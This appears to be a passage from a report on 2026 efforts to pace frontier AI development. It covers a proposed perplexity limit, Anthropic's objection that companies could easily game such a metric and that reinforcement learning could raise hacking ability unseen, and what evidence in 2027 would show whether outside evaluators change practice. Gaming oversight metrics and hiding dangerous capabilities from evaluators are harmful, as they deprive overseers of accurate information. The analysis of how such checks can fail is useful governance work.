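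Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 8 means that the model's predictions of the next word are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity means better prediction, so a limit would bar a company from going below a certain perplexity until it had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

Anthropic's Jared Kaplan answered four days later in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. He also expected a limit on perplexity to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This can make a model much better at hacking without making it any better at predicting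 ordinary text, so the limit could fail to restrain the most dangerous abilities.

The exchange got further than the September appeals because the two companies were arguing over a particular number. Kaplan's figures also help with a problem in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where pacing fails if a firm can speed up for a long time before its rival notices. But by early December the companies had not agreed on a measure or a limit, and competitors who agree to restrict what they make risk breaking antitrust law. Amodei says that some kinds of coordination will need the government's support. Altman has said that OpenAI does not need to wait for an antitrust exemption before working on safety.

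### Evidence to look for in 2027

The auditors' names should be public early in the year. Their contracts matter more, especially whether they can examine models used only inside the company and whether anyone outside it will read their findings. If a critical report from METR or another embedded evaluator were followed by a delayed release or a change in how the company trains its models, that would be good evidence that access had changed practice. A long run of reports with no visible consequences would be evidence against this, unless the companies had become very careful.

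A slowdown should be visible at several companies at once. If they published comparable capability figures every few months and all the figures began to rise more slowly, an agreement would be a more likely explanation than a technical problem at one company. The share of computing power that each company uses for safety research would also help show why it had slowed down, because a company could slow its releases just to save money. Its behaviour after a share sale would help too, because it would then have new investors to please.

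California's lawsuit may produce the most useful documents. If the court makes OpenAI hand over its plans from July to September, they could show who asked for the pause in training, when it ended, and whether the company was already discussing embedded evaluators before Jacob Coxon became publicly known.
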